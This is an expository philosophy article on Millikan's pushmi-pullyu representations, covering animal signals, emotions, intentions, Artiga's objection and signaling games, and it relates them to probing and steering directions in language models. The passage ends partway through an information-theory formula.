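# Pushmi-pullyu representations: states that describe and direct at once, in animals, emotions and neural networks

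## Describing, directing and what it means for a network to represent

A pushmi-pullyu representation is a single state that both describes how things are and directs what to do about it. The philosopher Ruth Millikan introduced the idea in 1995 and named it after the two-headed animal in Hugh Lofting's Doctor Dolittle stories. She started from simple signals, such as the call that brings a hen's chicks to food. Other philosophers have since applied the idea to human emotions. On their view, fear of a bear is one state that both registers the danger and prompts flight. The idea also bears on artificial neural networks. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside language models, the programs behind chatbots, that differ between harmful and harmless requests. By altering such patterns, they can make a model refuse more or fewer requests. Whether one of these patterns represents anything,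 and whether it describes, directs or does both, depends on what those words mean.

### One list, two uses

Most discussions start from an example in Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. If both say "butter" but the basket holds margarine, the shopper has bought the wrong thing and needs to change what is in the basket, while the detective has written the wrong word and needs to change the record. The detective's record has to fit the world, whereas the world has to fit the shopping list. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains.

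Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses the same example to define two terms. A representation's descriptive content is what is the case according to it, and can be true or false. Its directive content is what is to be done according to it, and can be satisfied or unsatisfied. The belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet has descriptive content, and the desire to keep off the rain has directive content. Neither is enough on its own to lead a person to the closet, since the person must both want to stay dry and know where to find an umbrella. Someone who has both the belief and the desire can reason from them to a trip to the closet. Practical inference is this kind of reasoning, from a representation of the facts and a separate representation of a goal to an action.

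Grammar is a poor guide to whether a representation describes or directs. "The door is open" has the form of a description, but Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that its content can be the instruction to shut the door. Shea also warns against calling a state descriptive if inputs cause it and directive if it causes outputs, because nearly every state in the middle of a working system would then count as both. Shea looks instead at what explains the system's success. A directive state contributes to success by bringing some condition about, and would be pointless if the condition already held. A descriptive state is useful because its condition does hold, or probably will by the time the system acts.

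### Error and function

A theory of representation has to allow for representations that are wrong. The simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails to do this because anything that causes the state by mistake becomes part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If the content of Joan's state is whatever causes states of that type, then the content is "a cat or a small fox", because small foxes are among the causes, and Joan was right.

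Millikan's answer is to tie representation to function, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. The proper function of a thing is the effect that explains why things of its type have persisted or multiplied. It need not be what the thing usually does. The eyeblink reflex, for example, goes off whenever an object comes too close to the eye, and most of these blinks keep nothing out. Keeping foreign matter out of the eye is still its proper function, because the few blinks that did so explain why animals still have the reflex. Some of the theories in the encyclopedia's survey allow learning, as well as natural selection, to supply functions. Any application to neural networks will have to rely on that possibility, since networks are trained and have no biological ancestors.

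A representation has a producer, which is the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, which is the mechanism that uses it. Each has a function. When a beaver senses danger and slaps the water with its tail, that beaver is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the mechanism that shoots out its tongue consumes the signal.

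What the signal represents depends heavily on its consumer, at least in theories like Millikan's. Papineau (2016) gives a general recipe in *Teleosemantics*. Suppose a consumer responds to representation R with behavior B, and the consumer's biological purpose is some end E. R then represents the condition C under which B will achieve E. For the beavers, R is the splash, B is diving and E is survival, so C is the presence of danger. The splash means danger even if beavers make most of their splashes because falling branches startle them. A splash without danger is a false alarm, so this account allows for error, which the causal theory did not.

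Applied to the frog, the recipe yields the content "frog food", because catching food is what makes a flick of the tongue worthwhile, although the frog's eye responds to anything small, dark and moving. Critics object that the method could make contents far too specific, for instance "food that carries no infection and has no crow standing next to it". Millikan replies that the frog's visual system has no access to any sign of such things, so it cannot have the function of indicating them. The same dispute matters for a neural network when we must decide whether a state represents "harmful request" or "request containing words that often go with harm".

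Millikan uses the notions of producer and consumer to define the two kinds of content more exactly. A representation is directive if it has the proper function of guiding its consumer to bring about a certain condition. It is descriptive if the consumer can do its job in the normal way only when a certain condition holds. A single state can meet both definitions.

### Value and valence

Neither definition mentions good or bad. Accounts of how a state represents something as good or bad usually start with emotion. A hiker who meets a grizzly bear appraises it as dangerous, has a racing heart and an unpleasant feeling, and tends to flee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) distinguishes the object of the hiker's fear, the bear, from the property that fear ascribes to its object, danger. People can fear almost anything, but to fear something is to take it as dangerous,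 much as to be angry about something is to take it as a slight and to be sad about it is to take it as a loss.

Evaluative content presents something as good or bad in some way, for example as dangerous or harmful. It can be descriptive, and therefore accurate or inaccurate. Fear of a bear behind thick glass is inaccurate because the bear is not dangerous there. Evaluative content also differs from an instruction. A hiker can recognize that a bear is dangerous and stand still, believing that running would make things worse, and an athlete can run at the sound of a starting pistol without finding anything dangerous in it. Evaluative content doesn't require a feeling either, since an engineer can calmly judge a bridge unsafe.

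The feeling side is called valence, the positive or negative character of an emotion or feeling. Joy has positive valence, while grief and fear have negative valence. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, treats it as a component that all such states share, distinct from the urge to act. On Carruthers's reading of the science, the appraisal of the bear causes both the urge to run and the negative valence, and neither effect causes the other. The nature of valence is still disputed. Carruthers thinks it represents value, while the main opponents of this view think it is a kind of command, roughly "less of this!". A conference paper, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), questions whether the word refers to a single thing. The word could cover both the pleasant or unpleasant character of experiences and a more abstract scale on which brains compare options.

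### How a language model computes

A language model takes in a text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a list, thousands of numbers long in large models, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list at every token position, drawing on the lists at earlier positions, so in the upper layers the list at the last word of a question can carry information about the whole question. The model uses the list at the last position to compute the probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford University, describes them as numbers that the model uses to compute its output text.

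The activations at one layer and one token position amount to a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. A direction is a line in that space along which some feature of the input or output varies. A common way to find one is to run the model on many texts that have the feature and many that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

*d* = (average with the feature) − (average without it)

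Suppose a network has only three activations, which average (2, 5, 1) on frightening texts and (2, 1, 1) on calm ones. The difference is (0, 4, 0), so only the second number separates frightening texts from calm ones. In a real model the difference is usually spread over many numbers, but the calculation is the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for such patterns on a large scale. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations. They call the pattern characteristic of each emotion an emotion vector.

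Researchers can read a direction or steer with it. To read it, they measure how far a new activation lies along *d*. A measurement that reads a feature from activations like this is called a probe. To steer, they change the activations along *d* while the model runs and observe the effect on its behavior. The simplest method is to replace an activation *a* with *a* + α*d*, where a positive α pushes toward the feature and a negative α pushes away from it. They can also delete the part of *a* that lies along *d*.

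How a model responds to its own activations depends on its training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of mostly human writing, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings after each batch to make its predictions slightly better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is not yet a good assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, until it behaves as they want. They usually want it to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help making a weapon. A model that has only been pretrained was trained on many texts about weapons and about people refusing things, but developers have not yet trained it to refuse such requests.

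### What reading and steering can establish

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem of interpretation for longer. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, explain the weakness of reading with an experiment about apples. A participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, and some neural response turns out to be higher for ripe ones. Pohl and colleagues measure how much the response reveals about ripeness as

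sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)

where *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about the feature *s* and *I*(*s*; *r*) is the part of that uncertainty which knowing the response *r* removes. The value runs from 0 to 1. If the experimenters use a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe and whose green ones are not, a response to color alone will score well for ripeness. Only apples that are ripe and still green give it away, since among apples of one color the response no longer carries any information about ripeness. Probes in language models run the same risk with every feature that travels with the one under study.

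Even a probe without this flaw would show only that the information is there, and the rest of the system might not use it. Pohl and colleagues therefore also ask whether later processes use the response, and they consider direct intervention the best evidence that they do. In one of their examples, experimenters stimulated neurons in monkeys' brains that respond most strongly to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted toward that direction. Steering is the equivalent intervention in a neural network. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly relies on probes to show that a state carries usable information and on interventions to show its role in behavior. It finds both kinds of evidence in Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello, and concludes that some of the network's behavior depends on representations.

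That conclusion rests on several methods together. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) accept less evidence in their survey of the field, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. If altering a representation changes the output in predictable ways, they take this to confirm that the network uses it for its decisions. Such steering certainly shows what a state can cause, but it doesn't confirm that the network normally uses the state that way. A strong push can move activations to places where no ordinary text would put them, and what happens there may reveal little about how the model normally works.

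Knowing how a network uses a state also does not settle what the state represents. Suppose that a direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and that adding it makes a model refuse requests it would otherwise accept. A purely descriptive state could produce both results if its content were that the request is harmful and later layers combined it with a separate goal of declining harmful requests. Altering it would change behavior for the same reason that changing someone's belief about whether their umbrella is in the closet or the office changes where they go, though the belief contains no instruction to go anywhere. A purely directive state with the content "refuse" could also produce both results, because harmful requests normally cause it and a probe for harm would therefore detect it. So could a state that triggers refusals but has no content. Reading a state shows what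 information it carries and steering shows what it can cause, but combining the two results does not by itself rule out any of these possibilities or a pushmi-pullyu representation.

Can a single state in a network both describe and direct, and what evidence would distinguish it from the alternatives? If such a state exists, would its directing role make it about value, so that any state that leads a model to refuse a request also represents the request as bad?

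## Millikan's argument for states that face both ways

Millikan's definitions allow a single state to have both descriptive and directive content. She calls such states pushmi-pullyu representations (PPRs), and spends much of the 1995 paper looking for them, first in animal signals and then in human perception, planning and speech. Her examples differ from one another more than their common name suggests, which matters for anyone hoping to find a PPR in a neural network.

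### How one state comes to have two contents

Millikan counts desires as directive even though most may never be fulfilled. These include the desire to square the circle, which is impossible, and the desire for rain tomorrow, which the person can do nothing to bring about. As with the eyeblink, occasional success is enough, and the systems that make and use desires have survived by getting some of them fulfilled.

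A belief can serve many purposes and still describe one thing. The belief that the umbrella is in the closet can lead someone to fetch it on a wet morning, or help them work out whether Susan has returned the one she borrowed. Both uses depend for their success on the umbrella being in the closet, and that condition is what the belief describes.

Even states that have never occurred before can have functions of this sort. A chameleon's skin rearranges its pigment to match whatever the animal is sitting on, and each coloring has the function of hiding the chameleon from predators, even if no chameleon has ever turned that color. Millikan says the same of someone's belief that persimmons cure mumps. The belief can have a function even if nobody else has ever held it, because it comes from mechanisms that have the function of forming beliefs to suit the situation. A language model is in a comparable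 position when it responds to a prompt that was not in its training data.

Millikan thinks a state gets its content from its role, so a state with both a descriptive role and a directive role can have a different content for each. On her view no content is neutral, whereas philosophers often treat a content, such as that it is raining, as something neutral that a thinker can believe, want or fear.

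### The hen's food call

A hen that finds food makes a characteristic call, and her chicks run to her and eat. Millikan derives the call's directive content from its effect on the chicks. She assumes that natural selection has favored only one such effect, bringing the chicks to the food and so nourishing them. The call's function is then to get them to come and eat, so its directive content is roughly "come here now and eat!"

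We find the call's descriptive content by asking when this response benefits the chicks. Chicks that run to a patch of bare ground waste their effort, and episodes like that can't explain why chicks still respond to the call. The response has the effect that selection favored only if there is food where the hen is calling. The call therefore also has the content "here's food now".

The descriptive content concerns where food is and the directive content concerns what the chicks do, so they can fail separately. If the hen calls over bare ground and the chicks come running, the description is false even though the chicks have done their best to comply. If she calls over a pile of grain and they stay put, the description is true but the directive is not satisfied.

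Millikan assumes that the hen's call leads the chick directly to action, without any all-purpose reasoning, and that the action varies with the world, so that the chick goes wherever the hen finds food. But the chick might instead respond as a human guest does to a remark about dinner, who comes to believe that there is food in the kitchen, wants to eat, and decides to go there. In that case the call would only describe, and the chick would supply the goal. Whether the call is a PPR therefore depends on what happens inside the chick, and watching chicks run toward hens may not settle that. Millikan calls her assumption reasonable but cites no experiments on chicks to support it.

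The link between signal and action is easier to see in the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the leopard alarm, look up at the eagle alarm and look down at the snake alarm. By Papineau's recipe, each call represents the danger that its response suits, since looking down does little to protect a monkey from an eagle. Millikan thinks these calls are probably PPRs, so each one would both describe the threat and direct the response.

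The honeybee's dance is a more awkward example. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances in a pattern that varies with the nectar's distance and direction, so the dance both describes where the nectar is and directs other bees to go there. But Millikan cites evidence from C. R. Gallistel's *The Organization of Learning* (1990) that bees have a mental map of their surroundings, and that the dance first causes them to mark a spot on it. She still counts the dance as a PPR provided that bees use the mark only to fly there, because the mark would then be a PPR itself. This is harder to accept given a footnote reporting that bees ignore a dance that points to a place where, in their experience, there is a large body of water. They seem to be checking the dance against stored information before they act, which is at least a step toward the reasoning that a PPR makes unnecessary.

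### Why a PPR is not a belief joined to a desire

Millikan argues that PPRs are more basic than pure descriptions and pure directives, and that the hen's call is therefore not a combination of "there is food here" and "come and eat". Pure descriptions and pure directives are useful only together, as when a belief and a desire lead someone to take an umbrella, so an animal needs some capacity for practical inference to benefit from either. A PPR already links a circumstance to a response. An animal could therefore live by PPRs alone without being able to reason from facts and goals. Its PPRs couldn't be beliefs joined to desires, because it would have no way to use beliefs or desires.

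An animal with beliefs can notice that there is grain behind the barn, do nothing about it because it isn't hungry, and go back the next day. It can also use the fact for a purpose unrelated to eating. An animal with desires can want something it doesn't yet know how to get. If chicks respond to the hen's food call as Millikan supposes, the call gives them none of these abilities. A chick has the information that there is food only as a prompt to go to it now.

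Millikan adds an evolutionary reason for thinking that PPRs came first. Organisms often become more complex when one structure with several jobs gives way to several structures with one job each. Beliefs specialize in facts and desires in goals, so both probably appeared later than states that did both jobs. This is a conjecture from a general pattern, without evidence about any particular line of animals. The argument about usefulness is stronger, since it explains how a simple animal could manage with PPRs when it could not manage with beliefs alone or desires alone. But it can't show that any given state is a PPR, because a state that merely set off running, without representing anything, would be simpler still.

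Millikan's argument for PPRs covers humans as well as simple animals. She expects that evolution has probably left a PPR in place wherever it does a job as well as a separate belief and desire would, and she thinks several such jobs remain in human minds.

### Perceptions and intentions

The psychologist James J. Gibson held that we perceive affordances, or opportunities for action, such as a path to walk on or a handle to grasp. Gibson did not want to speculate about inner representations, but Millikan thinks his idea makes perceptual states look like pushmi-pullyu representations. When someone looks across a cluttered room, their perception describes how the furniture is arranged and also represents ways of moving through the room. Millikan counts the second part as directive because there would be no reason to represent possible actions if one never took any of them.

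This is a much weaker sense of "directive" than the one that fits the hen's call. The call's function is to produce one response, whereas a room allows dozens of movements and a person makes only a few of them. Millikan compares affordances with desires, which also serve their function only by occasionally leading to their own fulfillment. But a desire favors one outcome over others, while seeing a gap between two chairs doesn't favor any movement until the person wants to be on the other side of the room. If the person has to use a goal to select which affordance to act on, then practical inference seems to be needed after all. Perception is a better candidate once the person is walking, when changes in the layout they see directly change their path.

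Imitation may involve something closer to the hen's call. Millikan cites Rizzolatti and colleagues (1988), who found that some cells in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area that helps prepare movements, fire both when the monkey is about to pick up a small piece of food with its fingers and when it sees another monkey do the same. Meltzoff and Moore (1983) observed a baby copying facial expressions forty minutes after birth. Millikan suggests that a single state in the infant may both represent what another person is doing and direct the infant to do it too. She rightly presents this as speculation, since recording from cells, like probing a neural network, doesn't show how the rest of the system uses them.

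Intentions are Millikan's most developed human example. Suppose someone intends to spend Tuesday in Boston. The intention is directive, since its function is to get them there. But a person can't sincerely intend to do something without believing they will do it, and they rely on that belief when they turn down a lunch at home that day. Philosophers who recognize only beliefs and desires have treated this as a puzzle about the concept of intention, asking whether intending includes believing by definition. Millikan proposes a biological explanation. To guide action, the brain must already represent what the person is definitely going to do. A second copy for planning would take up space and need extra machinery, so it would have been more efficient for the brain to evolve to reuse the original as a description.

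Intentions therefore work in the opposite direction from perceptions. The hen's call and the sight of a room make action vary with the world, while an intention makes a person's picture of the future vary with their goals. The directive and the description in an intention also have the same content, unlike those in the hen's call. If a person intends to be in Boston on Tuesday, the intention both directs them to be there and describes them as being there. If snow closes the airport and they can't get there, the directive is unsatisfied and the description is false for the same reason.

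Someone who turns down lunch because they will be in Boston is reasoning, with the descriptive side of their intention as a premise. So staying out of inference can't be what makes an intention a PPR. Its similarity to the hen's call is narrower: one state both describes and directs, and can lead to action without a further desire to supply the goal. Whether there really is only one state is an open question. Millikan's argument from economy gives some reason to expect it, but evolution does not always produce the most economical design, and only evidence about the brain could show whether it did here.

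### Norms, orders and performatives

Millikan thinks that people often grasp social norms in the same undivided way. A child who hears "we don't eat peas with our fingers" learns how people behave and how to behave, and may not have a separate thought for each. Some norms apply to everyone, like driving on the right, and others to people in a role, like the rule that the chair calls a meeting to order but does not vote. Many such norms benefit each person as long as the others follow them too. A state that produced both the behavior and the expectation that others would do the same could therefore hold a group together, though it might also pass on rules that coordinate nothing, such as the one about peas. Millikan says she is serious about this as a possible neural mechanism, and her case for it rests on how useful it would be.

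If such states exist, language should have ways to pass them on. English does this with ordinary declarative sentences, which Millikan thinks may be why PPRs are so hard to notice. An officer who says "You will report to the CO at 6 am sharp" is giving an order in the form of a prediction. This is a conventional use of the sentence form, so the soldier doesn't have to infer the order from a hint. When the order succeeds, it gives the soldier an intention to report directly, without first creating a desire to report and leaving the soldier to decide whether to act on it.

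"The meeting is adjourned" is a performative, a sentence that brings about what it announces. Suppose the chair says it at the proper time, but the members go on to debate three more motions. The sentence is true in one sense, because the chair's words are enough to adjourn the meeting, but false in another, because it creates the expectation that proceedings will now end, and they don't. Its directive content also goes unsatisfied. Millikan uses these three conditions to explain why people are inclined to call such a sentence both true and false. She suggests more tentatively that words like "rude", which describe something and invite an attitude toward it, are closely related to PPRs.

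### Is every representation a PPR?

Millikan's examples of pushmi-pullyu representations (PPRs) include calls, percepts, intentions, norms and orders. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014), Artiga argues that every representation must be a PPR. If so, the notion is not much use for studying networks, because calling a direction in a language model a PPR would add nothing to calling it a representation.

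Artiga's argument concerns roughly Millikan's version of teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain representation through function. It relies on her notion of a Normal explanation, which explains how something performed its function on the past occasions when it did so. The least detailed Normal explanation for a heart includes an oxygen supply, a closed circuit of vessels and regular electrical impulses, but leaves out background facts such as constant gravity.

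Red-backed salamanders illustrate how the notion determines what a signal represents. They forage less when the water around them carries the odor of predators, especially garter snakes, and some internal signal connects the odor to the change in behavior. Foraging less gives a salamander fewer chances to feed and mate, so in the past it was beneficial only when a predator was nearby. The least detailed explanation of why the behavior succeeded has to mention the predator, so Artiga concludes that the signal represents something like "there is a predator around".

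The argument itself has four premises:

1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with suitable functions. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making the state when some condition S holds. The consumer has the function of producing some effect E, and the least detailed Normal explanation of how it does so mentions S.
2. Any state in this position therefore has (a) a condition S that explains its consumer's success and (b) an effect E that the state has the function of making its consumer produce.
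3. A state describes its S.
4. A state directs its E.

It follows that every representation both describes and directs. The premises are a definition of representation and two rules for assigning content, so if they are true, they hold for every possible representation. This seems harmless for the salamander, whose signal would mean both "predator around" and "forage less!", but it also applies to beliefs about umbrellas. Artiga allows that some people could accept that all actual representations happen to have both kinds of content. He thinks it much harder to accept that a purely descriptive representation is impossible, and Millikan and her allies explicitly want to allow for such representations.

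The same conclusion undercuts what Artiga considers the main reason to believe in PPRs. Orders and desires clearly have directive content, so a theory of representation has to explain where that content comes from. PPRs seem to offer a first step because they give directive content to the simplest signals, and pure beliefs and pure desires could later develop from these. But if every representation must be a PPR, pure beliefs and pure desires can never develop. Artiga compares this theory with what he calls the Simple Account, on which simple signals only describe. The Simple Account doesn't explain desires either, but it needs only one kind of content instead of two.

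Artiga argues that a state that helps its consumer must help it with something. He is answering the objection that a state can help its consumer without having the function of making it do anything in particular. If no particular effects mattered, there would be no fact about which condition those effects depend on, and the state would have no definite descriptive content. He relies mainly on this argument when he discusses a more promising objection.

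### A repair for coupled states

Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) distinguishes coupled representations, which tie an input tightly to a response, as the salamander's signal does, from decoupled ones, which are available for many decisions, as human beliefs are. A defender of PPRs can use this distinction to limit premise 4, so that only coupled representations have directive content.

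Artiga finds this view in David Papineau's *The Roots of Reason* (2003), which holds that a state loses its directive content once it stops serving any specific behavioral routine. He also finds it in Millikan's later book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004), where she writes that some representations of the properties of objects "are not dedicated to particular practical purposes settled in advance" and denies that these are PPRs. On this view, whether a state is a PPR depends on how automatically it leads to behavior. A rat that has learned to press a lever when a light comes on has a PPR, even if it presses the lever only when it is also hungry.

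Artiga replies with an imaginary colony of beavers. When one of them slaps the water, some hide, some flee, some hurry to protect the burrow, some go to attack the intruder and some stop to think. The splash looks decoupled because it isn't tied to a single response. It still means that a predator is near, because all of these responses were useful only when a predator was near. Artiga argues that we can give the splash this meaning only if we treat a definite set of responses as the ones that mattered for selection. He takes this to show that the splash has the function of producing that set, and therefore directs it as well. Any decoupled representation with a definite descriptive content would then be a PPR, though its directive content might be vaguer than the hen's.

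This argument moves too quickly from a set of uses to an instruction. A state's past uses can determine which condition they all depended on, even if the state doesn't now direct any of those uses. If a chick ignores the hen's call, the call has failed to perform its function. But if someone knows that there is an umbrella in the closet and spends the day indoors with a book, the belief has not failed at anything. Artiga could say that the belief directs its owner to do whatever suits their desires, given where the umbrella is. But then every belief would direct its owner to do whatever suits their desires, and the desires would still determine the action.

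The beavers are harder to judge, because their varied responses fit two explanations and the example doesn't specify how each beaver arrives at its response. If each beaver learns from the splash that a predator is near and then consults its own goals, the splash only describes. If the splash itself prompts each beaver to protect the colony by whatever means are available, it has a directive content that several behaviors could satisfy.

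Artiga's second reply, about pure desires, is harder to dismiss. Limiting directive content to coupled states makes some PPRs purely descriptive, but it doesn't make any state purely directive. Any state that keeps its directive content has a consumer whose success depends on some condition, and by premise 3 the state describes that condition.

He extends the challenge to any other feature that might separate PPRs from other representations, such as being unconscious or representing only concrete things. The feature would have to be a real property of the states, and it would have to explain why their contents differ. Millikan's own views make such a feature harder to find. She treats representation as a continuum that begins with chemical messengers in the body, which are intentional "in the sort of way zero is a number". She also counts some quite sophisticated states as PPRs, such as the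 thought that we don't eat peas with our fingers, so the feature can't just be a lack of sophistication.

### Where the premises depart from the theory

According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (Millikan 2024), Millikan published a comment on Artiga's article in the 2023 volume of *Erkenntnis*, the journal that had published the article. She wrote the comment because several newer papers and dissertations were treating his conclusions as definitive. She thinks they rest on misunderstandings. She objects that his account of basic teleosemantics leaves out central features of her theory that are incompatible with his main argument. Her objection is fair, since premises 1 and 4 both differ from what she holds.

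According to premise 4, a state directs whatever effect it has the function of producing. This is broader than anything in the 1995 paper, where Millikan says that a directive representation guides its consumer to produce the representation's own satisfaction condition. Artiga quotes this definition, but his premise drops the requirement that the effect be what the representation represents. The umbrella belief has the function of helping its owner do things, such as arrive at work dry, but it doesn't represent arriving at work dry. Millikan can agree that every representation has the function of affecting its consumer and still deny that every such effect is part of its content, in which case the argument no longer shows that beliefs are directive.

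Her definition also has a gap, because the 1995 paper takes the notion of a satisfaction condition for granted and refers readers to earlier work. A critic can reasonably ask why coming to eat is the satisfaction condition of the hen's call and not just one of its effects. A natural answer, which fits Millikan's stress on variation, is that the response changes with the call. The chicks go to the barn if the hen calls from there and to the pond if she calls from the pond. No similar rule links the umbrella belief to an action, since people who want different things act differently on the same belief. Researchers could make the same comparison in a network by checking whether a state's effect on behavior stays the same when the model's goals change.

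Premise 1 wrongly gives every producer the function of making a state when some condition holds. That function suits descriptions, but Millikan's theory treats directives differently, as *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains. The producer of a directive makes a sign that will guide the consumer's action, and the consumer has the function of making the world match the sign. A desire can fit this pattern without describing anything. Someone who wants to keep dry will succeed only if there is an umbrella, a bus shelter or a friend with a car, but the desire doesn't vary with any of these and so gives its owner no information about them. A state can therefore fit the pattern for descriptions or the pattern for directives alone, and a PPR is a state that fits both.

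Hunger is harder to classify. The body normally produces it when food is running short, which is when eating does the most good, so hunger seems to describe a shortage as well as direct the animal to eat. Millikan treats desires in general as directive, so she would have to either count hunger as a PPR or explain why its match with the body's needs isn't part of its content. Thirst and other basic drives raise the same difficulty. Artiga's objection that too many states count as PPRs under the theory is therefore still partly convincing for drives, though it fails for beliefs.

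Artiga is also right that defenders of PPRs have not explained how pure beliefs and desires developed from them. They give examples of pure representations but no mechanism that would separate the descriptive content from the directive, and the 1995 paper offers only the general tendency of structures to specialize. An explanation would have to start with a state that directly triggers one response and show how a system with several goals came to use it. For example, a chick might at first run whenever it hears the call, and its descendants might come to remember where the call came from and return there only when hungry.

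## Tests for a double role from signaling models and animal behavior

A chick that runs to every food call and a chick that uses the call to decide where to eat will behave the same way when both are hungry. To tell them apart, we would have to change something, such as their hunger or their route to the food, and see how each responds. Philosophers have developed several tests of this kind, partly from mathematical models of signaling and partly from studies of animals. The tests give different results for some standard examples, including the honeybee's dance.

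### Informing and instructing

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signaling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meaning without prior agreement. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes the simplest version, which has a sender, a receiver, two states of the world, two signals and two acts. The sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

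The players can learn to communicate by trial and error. In one model, the sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each of these starts with one ball for each act. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal it stands for. The receiver then draws a ball from that signal's urn and performs the act it stands for. If the act was right, both players put their ball back and add another of the same kind, which makes the same choice more likely next time. They can eventually reach what Lewis called a signaling system, in which each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act.

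Lewis gave each signal in such a system two meanings. Franke explains in *Signal meaning* that the indicative meaning is the set of states in which the sender sends the signal, and the imperative meaning is the set of acts it triggers. If a signal is sent when a leopard is near and triggers climbing a tree, we can translate it as "leopard!" or as "climb!", and nothing in the game favors either translation. Franke (2012) says in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* that the meanings that evolve in these games look like hybrids of assertions and directives. A double role is easy to get in these games, but only because they have too few parts to produce anything else. Anyone who relied on this result would face Artiga's worry that every representation turns out to be a pushmi-pullyu representation.

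Lewis suggested that a signal informs if the sender just reports what they see and the receiver has to deliberate about what to do, and instructs if the sender deliberates and the receiver just acts. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, turns this idea into a game. Deliberation here means any information processing, conscious or not, that leads to an output such as a decision. In one state of the world, perhaps when a hawk is diving, the sender should deliberate and the receiver should act at once. In the other state, the receiver has time to deliberate and the sender should not. The players get a payoff only if the right player deliberates and the receiver performs the right act. Each player has sixteen possible strategies, and only two pairs of strategies succeed in both states. Huttegger proves that if the states are equally likely, evolving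 populations of senders and receivers will reach one of these two pairs from almost any starting mixture.

Some animal signals seem to divide this way. Huttegger reads the vervets' leopard alarm as an instruction, because the monkeys respond to it at once. After the snake alarm, they still have to look around and decide what to do, so the snake alarm could simply inform them. California ground squirrels have one alarm call for hawks and another for ground predators, but they sometimes use the ground call for a distant hawk and the hawk call for a nearby ground predator. Huttegger suggests that the hawk call tells other squirrels to respond at once, while the ground call informs them of a danger they have time to assess. The squirrels' behavior also fits a purely descriptive reading, on which the hawk call means "close" and the ground call means "far away".

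Huttegger treats the directness of the link between a signal and an act as a matter of degree, which suits real animals. But who deliberates is a separate question from whether a signal describes. The leopard alarm is correlated with leopards and also leads straight to climbing, which is why Millikan considers it a likely pushmi-pullyu representation. In Huttegger's game, too, every signal, even one that counts as an instruction, ends up perfectly correlated with one state and one act. According to Chen, Kevin Zollman made this objection in 2011 and offered a different game in which the two kinds of information separate.

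Zollman's game has two receivers who must do different things. Suppose Ana and Ben work on a farm. When the river rises, Ana should fill sandbags and Ben should move the cattle, and when a storm is coming they should swap jobs. A lookout could shout "river" or "storm" to both of them and let each remember which job to do. "River" identifies the state but not an act, since one hearer fills sandbags and the other moves cattle. The lookout could instead shout "sandbags" to one and "cattle" to the other. "Sandbags" identifies the act but not the state, because Ana hears it when the river rises and Ben hears it before a storm.

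This works only if we consider the two hearers together. Ana hears "sandbags" only when the river is rising, so for her the word goes with one state and one act, as in Lewis's game. Whether a signal seems to have a double role can therefore depend on how many of its consumers we examine. Someone who studies one mechanism that uses a state in a brain or a network may take the state for an instruction, while someone who finds several mechanisms that use it differently may take it for a description.

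Chen's own game has one receiver and a two-part message. One part tracks a feature that the sender can see. The other part marks whether that feature is enough to settle what to do, or whether the receiver must also check something that only the receiver can see. Chen counts the message as imperative if the feature is enough and as indicative if the receiver must also check. Players in computer simulations learned by the urn method, and in about a third of the fully successful arrangements they reached, each part of the message had its own meaning. Chen accepts that someone could read both parts as descriptions. The game still suggests a practical question about any signal, which is whether it settles the act alone or only together with other things the receiver knows.

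### Measuring the two roles

Real signals are rarely perfect, so it helps to measure how much information each one carries about states and about acts. Martínez and Klein (2016) apply signaling games to signals inside a single animal in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*. They count a signal as more imperative when many different states produce it and all of them call for the same kind of response. It is more indicative when one kind of state produces it and the best response depends on the situation. Pain can come from a cut, a strained muscle or a flame that has not yet burned the skin. In each case the animal should protect the affected body part, so Martínez and Klein conclude that pain is mostly imperative.

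The standard measure is mutual information, which Pohl and colleagues also use to score how much a neural response reveals:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

*H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains once we know *Y*. For two equally likely possibilities the starting uncertainty is 1 bit. If *Y* matches *X* with probability *p*, and is equally reliable for both possibilities, the remaining uncertainty is

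*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

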